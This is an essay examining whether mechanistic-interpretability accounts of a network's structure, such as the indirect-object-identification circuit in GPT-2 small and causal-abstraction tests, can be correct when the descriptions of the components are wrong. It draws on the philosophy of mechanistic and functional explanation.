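# Can an account of a neural network's structure be right when its account of the parts is wrong?

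## What structural claims and component descriptions say

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies what happens inside a neural network as it turns an input into an output. Its results usually combine two kinds of description. One covers how the network is organised, including which parts matter for a behaviour, how they connect, and what sequence of steps they carry out. The other covers what each part does and what information it carries. Both often appear in a single diagram of labelled boxes with arrows between them. The labels and the arrows rest on different evidence, so the arrows might be right even if the labels are wrong.

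### The parts of a language model

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token position. These numbers are activations: values that the network computes afresh for each input, unlike its weights, which stay fixed once training ends. The running list at each position is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds something back. Leaving aside a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the state after layer ℓ as a plain sum of the input's initial encoding and everything added since:

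h(ℓ) = h(0) + [Attn(1) + MLP(1)] + … + [Attn(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)]

The Attn terms come from attention heads, several of which run in parallel in each layer. A head moves information between positions. It assigns a weight to each position available to it and writes a transformed mixture of their contents into the current position. The MLP terms come from multilayer perceptrons, which transform each position separately. An MLP layer contains neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a simple nonlinear function. Heads, neurons and layers are *units*, parts that the architecture supplies.

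A unit need not correspond to one idea. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore often look for *features* instead, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as being written in French. The network usually represents a feature as a direction in the space of activations, and so as a pattern across many neurons. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have dimensions by letting these directions overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second model that researchers train to rewrite activations as sums of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, hoping that the entries are features.

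Polysemantic neurons alone do not prove superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample with two neurons. It starts with one feature on each neuron and rotates both feature directions by 45 degrees. Each neuron then responds to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular, so the features do not overlap.

### Circuits, and a task to try them on

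The standard worked example in this field is a small grammatical task, indirect object identification (IOI). The sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" should end in "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, performs it. Their measure was the logit difference, the network's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". Over 100,000 such sentences the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name outscored the wrong one 99.3% of the time. (*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives the same model an accuracy of only about 80%, probably because the right name there has to beat every other word and not just the other name.)

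Wang and colleagues' explanation is a *circuit*. One can draw everything a network computes as a graph, with nodes for the things computed and edges for the flow of information between them. A circuit is a subgraph that researchers claim produces the behaviour being explained. Its nodes may be units, such as the 26 attention heads in the IOI circuit, or they may be features, subspaces of the activations, or variables in an algorithm.

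Researchers find and check circuits by interfering with the network. In *ablation* they replace a node's activation with zero, an average, or a value from another input, and see what changes. The choice of replacement affects what the test can detect. Replacing a head's output with its average over sentences with many different names erases which name the head is writing but preserves that it is writing a name, so the test cannot detect the effect of whatever stays constant across the sentences. *Activation patching* copies a node's activation from a run on one input into a run on another, and *path patching* does this for a single connection, leaving the node's other effects unchanged.

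*Faithfulness* measures how closely the circuit alone reproduces the whole network's behaviour. When Wang and colleagues ablated every attention head outside their circuit, the logit difference fell by 0.46, to 87% of the full network's.

### Five claims in one diagram

A diagram of the IOI circuit makes at least five kinds of claim about what happens on the sentence above:

- membership: a certain late head, 9.9 (the numbers give layer and position), matters for the answer;
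- wiring: an earlier head, 8.6, affects the answer by way of head 9.9;
- role: head 9.9 copies the name it attends to;
- content: what head 9.9 writes represents "Mary";
- algorithm: the network finds the names, discards any that occurs twice, and outputs the one left over.

Claims about membership, wiring and algorithm are *structural claims*, while those about role and content are *component descriptions*. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes similar distinctions between a part's causal relevance, its causal role and the organisation of the roles. Some of its examples come from neuroscience.

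It is hard to establish even which parts belong to a circuit. Hu and colleagues cite zebra finches, in which suddenly silencing one brain region stops the song at once, while permanent damage to the same region causes only a temporary deficit, because the sudden intervention also disrupts areas downstream. The opposite problem occurs in GPT-2 small. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the heads of 9.9's type together, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. An experimenter relying on that result alone would have excluded the most important heads from the circuit.

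Even if heads 8.6 and 9.9 both matter, the arrow from 8.6 to 9.9 could be false, because 8.6 might influence the answer by another route while 9.9 locates "Mary" without input from 8.6. To test the arrow, Wang and colleagues patched only what 8.6 and three similar heads contribute to the *queries* of 9.9 and heads like it. A head's queries help determine where it attends. Attention shifted from "Mary" towards the first "John" and the logit difference dropped, which is decent evidence for the arrow.

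The same circuit shows that knowing which heads belong to it and how they connect is not enough to determine what each head does. Heads like 9.9, which Wang and colleagues call name movers, attend to "Mary" and raise that name's score. Two other heads late in the network also attend to names and write directly to the output, but they lower the score of the name they attend to. A diagram that placed and connected those two heads correctly but labelled them "copies the name" would have the structure right and the role backwards. Wang and colleagues distinguished the two kinds by testing the role directly. They simulated each head attending perfectly to a name and checked whether that name was among the head's five top-scoring tokens. It was more than 95% of the time for the three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

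A description of a component can get its role right and its content wrong. The role of head 8.6 and its three companions is to steer the name movers away from "John". They might do this by passing along the name "John" or by passing along a position, roughly "avoid the second word". Wang and colleagues built altered sentences in which the two signals point in opposite directions, and found that both had an effect, with position the stronger. They then tested the earlier heads that supply 8.6 with its information. Changing the position signal there produced at least 88% of the damage that patching 8.6's group does, while changing the name and leaving the positions alone produced less than 8%. So the label "represents the name John" would be wrong for those earlier heads, even though they belong to the circuit, feed the heads in the diagram, and help to rule out "John".

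Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, found a similar gap in a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on prompts that ask it to add or subtract clock times. Ablating five heads cut the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 on these prompts and by at most 0.486 on other kinds. Restoring the leading head's own activation over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage, and task information could be read from the selected heads. Quirke then tested whether the leading head represents addition by moving its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 in a control where the activation came from another subtraction prompt. The head was carrying general context from the prompt. Quirke concludes that necessity, readability and repair together do not show that this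 head carries the operation, but does not rule out that something else in the model does.

The algorithm is a separate claim. What GPT-2 small should do on IOI sentences can be described by either of two rules, "output the name that occurs once" or "output the name that is not the subject of the last clause", and on ordinary examples they always agree. They give different answers when an extra sentence in the middle says that Mary had a good day, so that her name appears twice before the passage ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to". The grammatical rule still gives "Mary", but the first rule gives no name, because both names now occur twice. Wang and colleagues found that on passages like this the network ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%, whereas an extra mention of "John" did no harm. This supports their view that the network relies on detecting duplicates.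 But the three-step algorithm, taken literally, doesn't explain why the network still ranked the right name higher the other 77% of the time, and an account could be right about every head's role and content on the original sentences and still leave this unexplained.

The five claims do not form a general chain in which each implies the next. For example, someone could be right about the algorithm and wrong about which heads carry it out. Shi and colleagues give a similar warning about the six levels they use to grade evidence about features.

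### Wrong, underdetermined and coarse

A component description can fall short in three ways. It is *wrong* if the network is not as described. It is *underdetermined* if an incompatible description passes the same tests. It is *coarse* if it is true but leaves out detail.

A description of head 8.6 can be underdetermined, wrong or merely coarse. Wang and colleagues' basic method was to patch in activations from sentences with three unrelated names. No name repeats in those sentences, so the patch removes both the name signal and the position signal, and a drop in performance fits either label equally well. At that stage, the content of the head was underdetermined. The altered sentences then separated the two signals, and the claim that the head carries *only* the name turned out to be wrong. The coarser description, that the head carries information about which name to avoid, was true throughout.

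A description is wrong if it doesn't match the network, and underdetermined if the evidence fits a rival description equally well. An underdetermined description may therefore be true or false. Finding such a rival removes the justification for asserting the first description but doesn't refute it, and a new experiment may restore that justification.

Evidence can also fail to settle which structural claim is right. Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a smaller one that left out the heads that lower the right name's score and the heads that stand in for missing name movers. The smaller circuit was at least as faithful, with a logit difference within 0.1 of the full network's. The researchers could tell the circuits apart only by removing the same heads from each circuit and from the full network, then checking whether the circuit and the network still behaved alike. The smaller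 circuit did clearly worse when they removed heads at random or removed whole classes of heads, though a more determined search found removals that left large gaps between the network and both circuits.

The wording of papers often hides this. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) reports a pilot study in which a language model compared the claims in interpretability papers with the strength of their methods. One common overclaim came from the definite article, since "the circuit" implies that there is only one and patching does not establish that. Lin and Liu (2026) write more generally in *Position* that "validation is not identification". Passing a test does not single out a circuit or a label unless added assumptions exclude its rivals. They found no section setting out such assumptions in the ten papers they audited, but they picked the papers by hand, so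 the count is only suggestive. The gap between validation and identification is even wider for whole algorithms. According to *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), behaviour is weak evidence for any claim about how a system computes, as one would expect from the two rules for finding "Mary".

Feature descriptions have a similar problem. Shi and colleagues note that one may be able to read a feature's value accurately from the activations even though the direction that encodes it remains unidentified. Barez and colleagues note that a direction which reliably makes a model refuse requests, or stop refusing, need not be the only way the model represents refusal. If there are others, a description of refusal in terms of that direction is probably better called incomplete than wrong, unless it was claimed to be exhaustive.

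Coarseness is the least serious of the three shortcomings, but also the easiest to misuse. Wang and colleagues call their notion of a circuit "more coarse-grained" than an earlier one whose nodes were features, but a map of attention heads can be accurate without showing what is inside each head. Hu and colleagues suggest that an explanation may stay stable at a higher level while the components beneath it change. They cite findings that circuit-level algorithms remained relatively consistent over training and across model sizes, even as different components came to implement them. These findings are good evidence that the higher level can be stable while the components change. They don't show that an account of an algorithm can be right when the descriptions of its components are false, because those descriptions may have been correct at each stage.

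It is an abuse to retreat to a coarser description after a precise one has failed, then say the account was right all along. For example, if "copies the name" turns out to be the wrong description of an attention head, a researcher could say instead that the head "does something with names". But the first label predicted which word's score would rise, and the second predicts almost nothing. A fair test is whether the researchers originally claimed the coarser version and whether it still rules anything out.

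### The question in these terms

Claims of membership, wiring and algorithm can be true of a network when the component descriptions are merely coarse. The more interesting question is whether they can be true when the claims of role and content about the same nodes are wrong or underdetermined. The mislabelled heads in GPT-2 small suggest that claims of membership and at least some wiring can be true even when a label is flatly wrong. The algorithm is a harder case. "Discard any name that occurs twice" is a step in the network's computation only if some nodes do the discarding, so a claim about the steps seems to contain claims about roles. It is not obvious how many of those role claims can be false before the claim about the steps is false too.

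*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) lists among the field's unsettled questions whether researchers should look for a single correct way to divide a network into parts, and what determines the content of a model's representations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also includes the lack of solid theoretical foundations for current decomposition methods among the problems still to be solved. If a network can be divided in several equally good ways, even membership, the most modest of the five claims, assumes something about the parts, because whether a node matters depends on which division the researcher has chosen.

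## The view that structure can be established without describing the parts

Some philosophers of psychology and some neural network researchers think one can discover how a system is organised without first settling what its parts are. They would work out the steps the system goes through and test the result, while leaving open what each part represents. The philosophical version came first, and it explains why someone might want such descriptions.

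### Explaining a capacity through simpler capacities

In the mid-twentieth century, Carl Hempel and Ernest Nagel treated statements such as "the function of the heart is to circulate the blood" as attempts to explain why vertebrates have hearts. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, argued that such statements cannot explain this. Artificial pumps circulate blood too, so we can deduce from circulation only that something is pumping. The heart's function instead explains how the system around it behaves, in this case how blood gets round the animal. An explanation that mentions only pumping still works if a surgeon replaces the heart with a pump.

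In 1983 Cummins published a bolder version of this view, which Weiskopf (2011) discusses and defends in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*. Cummins explains a capacity of a system by listing simpler capacities of the *same* system and the order in which the system exercises them. His example is an afterimage on a wall, which seems to shrink as the viewer walks towards it. The viewer can register the size of an image on the retina, judge the distance to the wall, and calculate an apparent size from the two. The image on the retina stays the same size while the distance falls, so the calculated size falls. These are all abilities of the person, and the explanation does not say which parts of the brain are responsible for them. Cummins held that an analysis like this seems to put "no constraints at all" on how the system divides into components.

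The philosopher Carl Craver objects that without components, such an analysis either redescribes what we wanted to explain or gives only one way in which it might come about. Weiskopf replies that evidence can favour one analysis over another even when nobody has identified any components. Suppose someone proposes that a child does division by copying numbers, multiplying and adding. Researchers can look for separate evidence of each ability, and they may find that the child divides in some other way. Weiskopf also thinks that a well-supported model may contain elements that match no part of the system. (Mechanists answer that such models are only sketches of mechanisms, as Povich, in *Mechanisms and Model-Based Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, argues about Weiskopf's own examples.)

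Weiskopf's reply seems right within limits. Wang and colleagues' test with the extra sentence about Mary gave evidence about GPT-2 small's algorithm, and they could have run it without examining any attention heads. But the test supported only a rough account of the algorithm's steps.

Structural realism extends a similar idea to whole scientific theories. John Worrall, who revived the position in 1989, used the example of Augustin Fresnel, who in the 1820s worked out how much light a surface such as glass reflects and how much it lets through. Fresnel assumed that light was a vibration in an elastic ether. There is no such ether, but Maxwell's later theory, in which light consists of electric and magnetic fields, yields the same equations. Worrall concluded that Fresnel was right about the relations even though he was wrong about the things they relate.

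Fresnel's theory of light is an attractive precedent for keeping a circuit diagram's arrows while giving up its labels. However, physicists could tell which part of his theory would last only once they had Maxwell's, and a researcher who decides afterwards which part of a diagram counted as "structure" can almost always claim to have been right. Fresnel's equations also relate quantities such as angle and brightness, which physicists can measure without knowing what light is. The equivalent for a neural network would be a claim about its organisation that researchers can state in advance and check by measurement.

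### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is the best-developed attempt to make such claims precise. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if intervening on the algorithm's variables has the same results as making matching interventions on the network. This approach rests on the idea, stated in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), that having a particular causal structure means satisfying a set of statements about what would happen under interventions. If that is correct, researchers can establish the structure by confirming those statements, without an account of what each neuron represents.

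*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the formal definitions. The researcher writes the algorithm as a set of variables, with a rule for calculating each one from others. The researcher then chooses an *alignment*, which assigns each variable a group of activations in the network and maps that group's values to the variable's values. The groups cannot overlap, and activations that belong to no group are left out of the account.

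The test, called an interchange intervention, applies activation patching to the algorithm as well as the network. The researcher runs the algorithm on a *base* input but sets one variable to the value it has on a *source* input, then patches the matching group of activations in the network. The algorithm and the network should then give the same output.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) introduces the method with a network that adds three integers. An invented network, small enough to check by hand, shows how it works. The proposed algorithm for a + b + c goes through an intermediate sum:

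s = a + b, then output = s + c

The network has three hidden neurons (with no nonlinear step, to keep the arithmetic simple):

h₁ = a + 3b, h₂ = a − b, h₃ = c

output = ½h₁ + ½h₂ + h₃

The alignment matches s with the pair h₁ and h₂, and the map takes their average. The base input is (3, 1, 5) and the source input is (2, 4, 1).

| Run | s | Algorithm's output | h₁, h₂, h₃ | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
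| Base | 4 | 9 | 6, 2, 5 | 9 |
| Source | 6 | 7 | 14, −2, 1 | 7 |
| Base, with s from the source | 6 | 11 | 14, −2, 5 | 11 |

In the last row, both outputs are 11, which neither input produces by itself. The outputs agree for every choice of base and source because the average of h₁ and h₂ is always a + b.

Trained networks rarely agree this perfectly, so researchers report interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA):

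IIA = interventions on which the two outputs agree ÷ interventions run

An IIA of 1 means that the network and the algorithm gave the same output under every intervention tried. If the base and the source are always the same input, swapping the values changes nothing, and IIA measures only how often the network and the algorithm give the same answers without intervention.

The method can distinguish between algorithms that behave identically. One could also add three numbers by computing t = b + c and then a + t. This gives the right sum on every input. If the network worked this way, taking t from the source run would make the output 3 + 5 = 8, but no combination of the three neurons makes the network output 8 when copied from that run.

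The example also separates structure from content, as this view requires. Neither h₁ nor h₂ holds the sum a + b, so a researcher who labelled h₁ "the sum of a and b" would be wrong (copying h₁ alone gives 13). The test doesn't settle what the pair holds either. Together the two neurons preserve a and b separately, so one could equally describe the pair as storing two numbers that the network adds only at the output. That description passes all the same interventions. The test does establish that a and b reach the output through a node that c bypasses, and this claim about wiring is correct under either description of the node. It leaves open whether the network adds a to b *first*, which concerns the order of the steps.

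The result also depends on which alignments the researcher allows. The three neurons preserve all three inputs, so a researcher who is allowed to recombine them can isolate the combination that equals b + c, copy over only that, and get 8 after all. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows, under mild assumptions, that causal abstraction rules out almost nothing when the alignment map can be any function. A defender of the view must therefore restrict the alignments before running the test, which means assuming something about what the network's parts are like.

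Geiger and colleagues prefer to stay neutral about the right units and treat each proposed division of a network as a hypothesis to test by experiment. In one of their examples, a network receives two pairs of shapes and decides whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain identical shapes or both contain different ones. The obvious algorithm checks whether the shapes in each pair are identical, then compares the two results. Researchers can't tell from the trained network's weights whether it uses this algorithm. But they can learn a rotation of its hidden activations that aligns the algorithm's variables with directions in the rotated space, without having to say what any individual neuron does.

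Geiger and colleagues also show that every alignment amounts to some combination of ignoring variables, grouping them, and treating different values as the same. All of these discard information about the parts, which can improve an explanation. They borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. Saying that the bird pecked because the target was crimson would be more detailed than saying it pecked because the target was red, but it would misleadingly suggest that the shade mattered, since the bird would have pecked at a scarlet target too.

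A structural account may fit a trained language model only partly. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) studies GPT-2 small trained to add three numbers between 1 and 10. It compares five hypotheses about what each layer holds: all three numbers separately, the sum of one of the three possible pairs alongside the remaining number, or the full total. Comparing the hypotheses' IIA layer by layer shows how the sum progresses. The paper uses this task to show the problems with partly faithful abstractions, and proposes combining several algorithms to address them. The combination is still a structural account, though less tidy than "the network adds a to b and then adds c".

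### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Causal abstraction requires someone to propose an algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to avoid this requirement. Their method, Congruity, estimates whether two models run the same algorithm without requiring the user to know what that algorithm is.

Disabling or altering a component that plays no part in a behaviour should produce a slightly different network that still runs the same algorithm. Sun and Toneva make such a variant of model A and check whether A's activations are more similar to those of the variant or to those of model B. They measure similarity by how accurately a linear transformation can turn one set of activations into the other. They then do the same starting from model B, and repeat the procedure with new variants.

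If A and B run different algorithms, each should nearly always be closer to its own variant. If they run the same one, B is in effect just another variant of A, and A's own variant should be the closer of the two only about half the time. The score reflects this:

Congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

Here n is the number of rounds, each with two comparisons, and s is the number of comparisons in which a model was closer to its own variant. A score of 1 means that this happened in half of the comparisons, and the score falls to 0 if it happened in all of them.

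Sun and Toneva first tried the method on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They devised six algorithms for it. Four begin by sorting the list, and one of these then checks whether odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for duplicates, for example by replacing each number with a count of the smaller numbers in the list and checking whether any count occurs twice. Sun and Toneva built a transformer for each algorithm and generated 100 implementations of each, with between 2 and 6 layers and very different widths. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so it was hard to tell from their behaviour which algorithm each one used.

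Congruity was high between implementations of the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 within the sorting family and 0.01 between the sorting algorithms and the ones that look for duplicates. So the method separated the algorithms and also showed that some were more alike than others, without using a description of any component.

But the researchers did need such descriptions to set up the experiment. They produced the implementations by training new networks to respond to interventions as the original did, and they knew the original's variables. The result therefore shows that Congruity agrees with causal abstraction when someone has already worked out the parts. This is a sensible way to calibrate a method, but it is weaker evidence about networks whose parts nobody understands.

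Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 models with Pythia models of several sizes on the IOI task from the previous section. Earlier circuit studies had found that GPT-2 small and medium share a circuit for this task, and that Pythia models consistently use a different one. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by replacing the outputs of heads outside the known circuits, and compared activations on 200 sentences. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. However, Pythia-160M was more congruent than expected with GPT-2 medium, and so was Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva suggest that similarities between the models' name movers might explain this.

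These numbers match what the circuit studies found, but they could have another explanation. The two families were trained on different text and differ in architectural details, and either difference could make activations more alike within a family regardless of the algorithm. The experiment with the ten-number lists partly addresses this problem, because the architecture varied while the algorithm stayed the same. A stronger test on language models would compare two members of one family that solve a task in different ways.

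Sun and Toneva also used Congruity to compare tasks. They measured how similar GPT-2's circuit for naming parts of speech is to its process for predicting the next token. The score was 0.48 across all tokens. It was significantly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, and no different from the average for articles and prepositions. This fits their expectation that the first group would depend mostly on grammar and the second more on meaning, though they chose the groups by rough judgement.

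Congruity requires knowing in advance which components are irrelevant to the behaviour. For IOI, Sun and Toneva identified these from published circuits. They point out that the method needs only a set of components that can be removed one at a time without affecting the behaviour, which is much easier to find than a circuit. Relying on such a set looks risky in GPT-2 small, because other heads can compensate for a removed name mover and make it look irrelevant.

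The linear measure of similarity is another assumption. Two networks could run the same algorithm but encode its variables in ways that no linear transformation relates, and Congruity would score them as different. By choosing which components to alter, the user also sets a level of abstraction, deliberately or not, which determines how much two networks can differ and still count as running the same algorithm.

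Sun and Toneva accept that researchers can know that two models are equivalent without knowing what either one is doing. They hope that researchers could interpret a small model such as Pythia-160M and apply the result to Pythia-2.8B. This would save a lot of work, but researchers would still have to interpret the small model, and any mistakes in that interpretation would carry over to the large one.

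### Every circuit interprets itself

Sun and Toneva define an interpretation as a causal model that abstracts a circuit and approximately reproduces its output. Any circuit meets this definition as an interpretation of itself, so every circuit has a perfectly faithful interpretation from which nobody learns anything. At the other extreme, a single-variable model that maps the input to the network's output fits every network that behaves the same way. If structural claims can be this easy to satisfy, it is unclear what establishing one achieves.

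Sun and Toneva's answer is a quantity they call *interpretive compression*, the largest distance between any two networks of a given architecture that implement an interpretation under the permitted alignments. A circuit that serves as its own interpretation, under one fixed alignment, has a single implementation and therefore zero compression. The single-variable model, under unrestricted alignments, has the maximum compression. A useful interpretation lies between these extremes, covering many different networks but excluding some that produce the same outputs. In the adding example, "a and b reach the output through a node that c bypasses" is such a claim, provided the nodes must be groups of whole neurons.

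This disposes of the charge that all structural claims are trivial. It doesn't say how much compression a good interpretation should have, and the amount depends on the permitted alignments, so the need to restrict them comes back. Compression also has a cost, which appears in one of Sun and Toneva's theorems. For two interpretations A₁ and A₂, with κ standing for compression,

distance(A₁, A₂) ≤ κ(A₁) + κ(A₂) + difference in activations + error terms

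When both interpretations are highly compressed, the right-hand side is large even if the activations match perfectly, so similar activations guarantee very little about whether the algorithms are the same. The more an account of structure leaves out about the parts, the less one can infer from two networks having similar activations.

### Working out what a part does from its connections

A more ambitious defence of the view starts from the connections and derives the parts' labels from them. This should be possible if a part's role is its contribution to the system around it, as Cummins's account of functions suggests. Researchers commonly work in the other order, first labelling a feature by collecting the texts on which it is most active and asking a language model what those texts have in common.

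Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, present two methods for doing this. Both rely on transcoders, which are separately trained models that imitate an MLP layer using a small number of active features at a time. An earlier feature's contribution to a later one is then a product of two numbers:

contribution = activation of the earlier feature × strength of the connection

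Unlike the activation, the strength of the connection does not depend on the input, so researchers can calculate it from the weights without running any text through the model.

The first method, WeightLens, uses these fixed strengths. It finds the tokens whose encodings have an unusually strong connection to a feature, and adds tokens from the descriptions of earlier features that feed strongly into that feature. It then runs each candidate token through the model and keeps only those that activate the feature. An optional step then adds the tokens that the feature promotes in the output.

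In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the resulting descriptions were at least as good as the standard ones on two measures: whether a language model could use the description to write text that activates the feature, and whether that text activates it more than random text does. They did worse on a measure of whether the feature responds *only* to what the description mentions. Coverage is the bigger limitation, since WeightLens produced validated descriptions for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. The rest mostly depend on context, which the fixed connections do not capture. The standard method also did poorly on these features, so they may simply be hard to describe.

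CircuitLens is for features that depend on context. It traces which earlier tokens contributed, through the attention heads, to a feature's activation, and which output tokens the feature then influenced. It also groups texts by the components that contributed to the activation, in case the feature activates for several reasons. A language model then describes the feature from the tokens that mattered, without having to find them in the full text.

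Two features in Gemma-2-2B show what this adds. One, in layer 12, was active on words with no obvious common theme. Tracing its inputs showed that these words referred to things already mentioned, or came with a marker such as "the", "this" or "former". For another, in layer 21, the connections showed that its main effect was to make the model write phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on". It was active on the word "on" and on certain verbs, so someone looking only at its activations might have labelled it as a feature for those words, which would have been plausible but misleading.

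Both methods use more than the connections. WeightLens begins with tokens, whose meaning researchers already know, and its validation step relies on activations. CircuitLens needs a collection of texts, and a language model to write the descriptions. Both also assume that the transcoder's features are the parts, so they can't show that these are the right parts. Descriptions from both methods, like the standard descriptions, scored poorly on whether changing a feature's activation affects the output as the description implies. Golimblevskaia and colleagues attribute the low scores to redundancy between features.

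If the approach works, a detailed enough account of the connections would determine what each part does, so a false claim about a part's role would contradict that account. The account of the connections could be right while the claims about roles are wrong only if it were coarse enough to be compatible with more than one role, as a map of attention heads is.

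## The view that structure is only as good as the account of its parts

Mechanists are philosophers who explain what a system does by describing its parts, what each part does, and how the parts are arranged. They would not accept a diagram as an explanation if its boxes matched nothing in the system. Craver's *When mechanistic models explain* gives two examples of models that get the behaviour right without explaining it. Ptolemy's astronomy traces the paths of the planets across the night sky but doesn't explain why they move that way. A machine made of Tinker-toys can play noughts and crosses as well as a person, yet nobody thinks a blueprint of its gears explains how people play.

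Franklin-Hall (2016) writes in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* that mechanists require a "largely veridical" representation of the system responsible for the behaviour. Craver (2014) more strictly holds that a representation conveys explanatory information only when it describes the real structures that explain the phenomenon. "Largely" allows some error about the parts, but it is not obvious how much a structural account can tolerate.

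### Possible mechanisms and actual ones

Craver grades models on two scales, which Weiskopf describes and then criticises. One scale runs from *how-possibly* models, which are loose conjectures about what might produce a behaviour, to *how-actually* models, which describe the real parts and activities. Many early computer simulations of vision were how-possibly models. A programmer could write one without believing that the human visual system contains the symbols and comparisons in the program.

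The other scale runs from sketches to complete models. A *mechanism sketch* leaves gaps, or fills them with words such as "regulate" and "process" in place of details nobody has worked out. An ideally complete model includes everything relevant.

Weiskopf argues that the scale from how-possibly to how-actually measures the evidence for a model, since a guess may turn out to be accurate. He also argues that the scale from sketches to complete models confuses whether the elements of a model exist in the system with how finely the model divides the system. For example, one can correctly describe the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, as having three parts without mentioning its cell types.

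These distinctions correspond to the three ways a component description can fall short. A how-possibly description is underdetermined, a description that names parts the system lacks is wrong, and one that divides the system into large pieces is coarse. Weiskopf objects that calling a description a "sketch" doesn't tell us whether it is wrong or only coarse.

### The argument that functional analyses are incomplete

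In 2011 Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver used the idea of a sketch against Cummins's view that one can analyse a capacity into simpler capacities without identifying components. *Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question* quotes their argument, which has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Psychological explanations are functional analyses.
2. Functional analyses are mechanism sketches.
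3. Mechanism sketches are incomplete mechanistic explanations.
4. Therefore, psychological explanations are mechanistic explanations.

In *Functional Analyses, Mechanistic Explanations, and Explanatory Tradeoffs*, Barberis attributes three theses to Piccinini and Craver: functional analysis and mechanistic explanation are explanations of the same kind, functional analysis is a type of mechanistic explanation, and functional analyses are unsatisfactory sketches of mechanisms. Only the third bears directly on whether an account of structure can be satisfactory without an account of the parts.

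The disputed premise is that functional analyses are sketches. Piccinini and Craver argue that if a simpler capacity helps to explain the whole, and is not just an arbitrary slice of it, then specific components, or arrangements of them, must have that capacity. Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, identifies a hidden step in this argument. Piccinini and Craver infer that a description of the activities alone is incomplete because an activity depends on the things that perform it. For example, nothing gets copied unless something does the copying. According to Rumana, their critics accept the dependence, but most reject the inference. They think one can describe what happens, and in what order, without describing what does it.

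Weiskopf similarly rejects Craver's premise that an analysis without components can offer nothing more than redescriptions or how-possibly models, though he mostly accepts that these don't explain anything. Researchers can test such an analysis against evidence and make it more precise. For instance, they might specify whether people rotate a mental image in steps of two degrees or five, without saying where in the brain this happens.

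Rumana discusses an example that another critic, Lawrence Shapiro, takes from a 1969 experiment by Saul Sternberg. Participants saw a list of numbers and, after a delay, had to say whether a test number had been on it. They took equally long whether or not the number had been on the list. If they had stopped searching as soon as they found a match, they would have been faster on average when there was one. Sternberg concluded that they checked the whole list before responding. The response times are evidence for this algorithm over one that stops at a match, even though Sternberg's conclusion doesn't specify any part of the brain.

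Rumana concedes that the mechanists' argument fails for cases like this, and she defends it only for full explanations of individual events. Sternberg asked why the response time was *this* rather than longer or shorter, which is a contrastive question. Answering such a question requires only the factor that makes the difference. To explain why Socrates died rather than lived, we need to cite little more than the poison, whereas a full explanation of his death would include everything that made any difference to it. For general kinds of behaviour, Rumana allows that the sequence of activities may be stable across systems built from different parts, which is a good reason to leave the parts out.

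Rumana's restriction partly supports both sides when applied to circuits. Wang and colleagues used logit difference to study a contrast, why GPT-2 small predicts "Mary" rather than "John", so an account of the steps might answer their question with little detail about the heads. But they were explaining one network, so the benefit of generalising across systems with different parts doesn't justify leaving out the parts of GPT-2 small.

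*The Distinctness Question* argues that Piccinini and Craver's case rests on how psychologists *should* support their theories, which doesn't show what functional analyses actually are. It also argues that a diagram containing no terms for neural structures counts as a mechanism sketch only if its author intended the boxes to refer to such structures. The second objection matters less in interpretability, because researchers usually say which heads their boxes stand for, or supply an alignment. They are therefore making claims about particular parts, which can be false.

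Weiskopf's most awkward example for mechanists is John Hummel and Irving Biederman's 1992 model of object recognition, which has a component they knew to be unrealistic. The model breaks objects down into simple solid shapes such as blocks and cones. To group features that belong together, it makes the cells that detect them fire in synchrony, through links that work at infinite speed. The brain has no such links, although distant regions of it do appear to synchronise. Like people, the model recognised objects about as well when their images were resized or mirrored, but less well when they were rotated.

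The model could therefore be right that synchrony groups features but wrong about what produces the synchrony. Its match with human performance is only modest evidence that it is right, since many competing models of object recognition exist. A mechanist could also reply that "something synchronises these cells" already describes a component's role. On this view, the false description does little harm because a true, coarser description provides the explanation.

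### The same demand in interpretability

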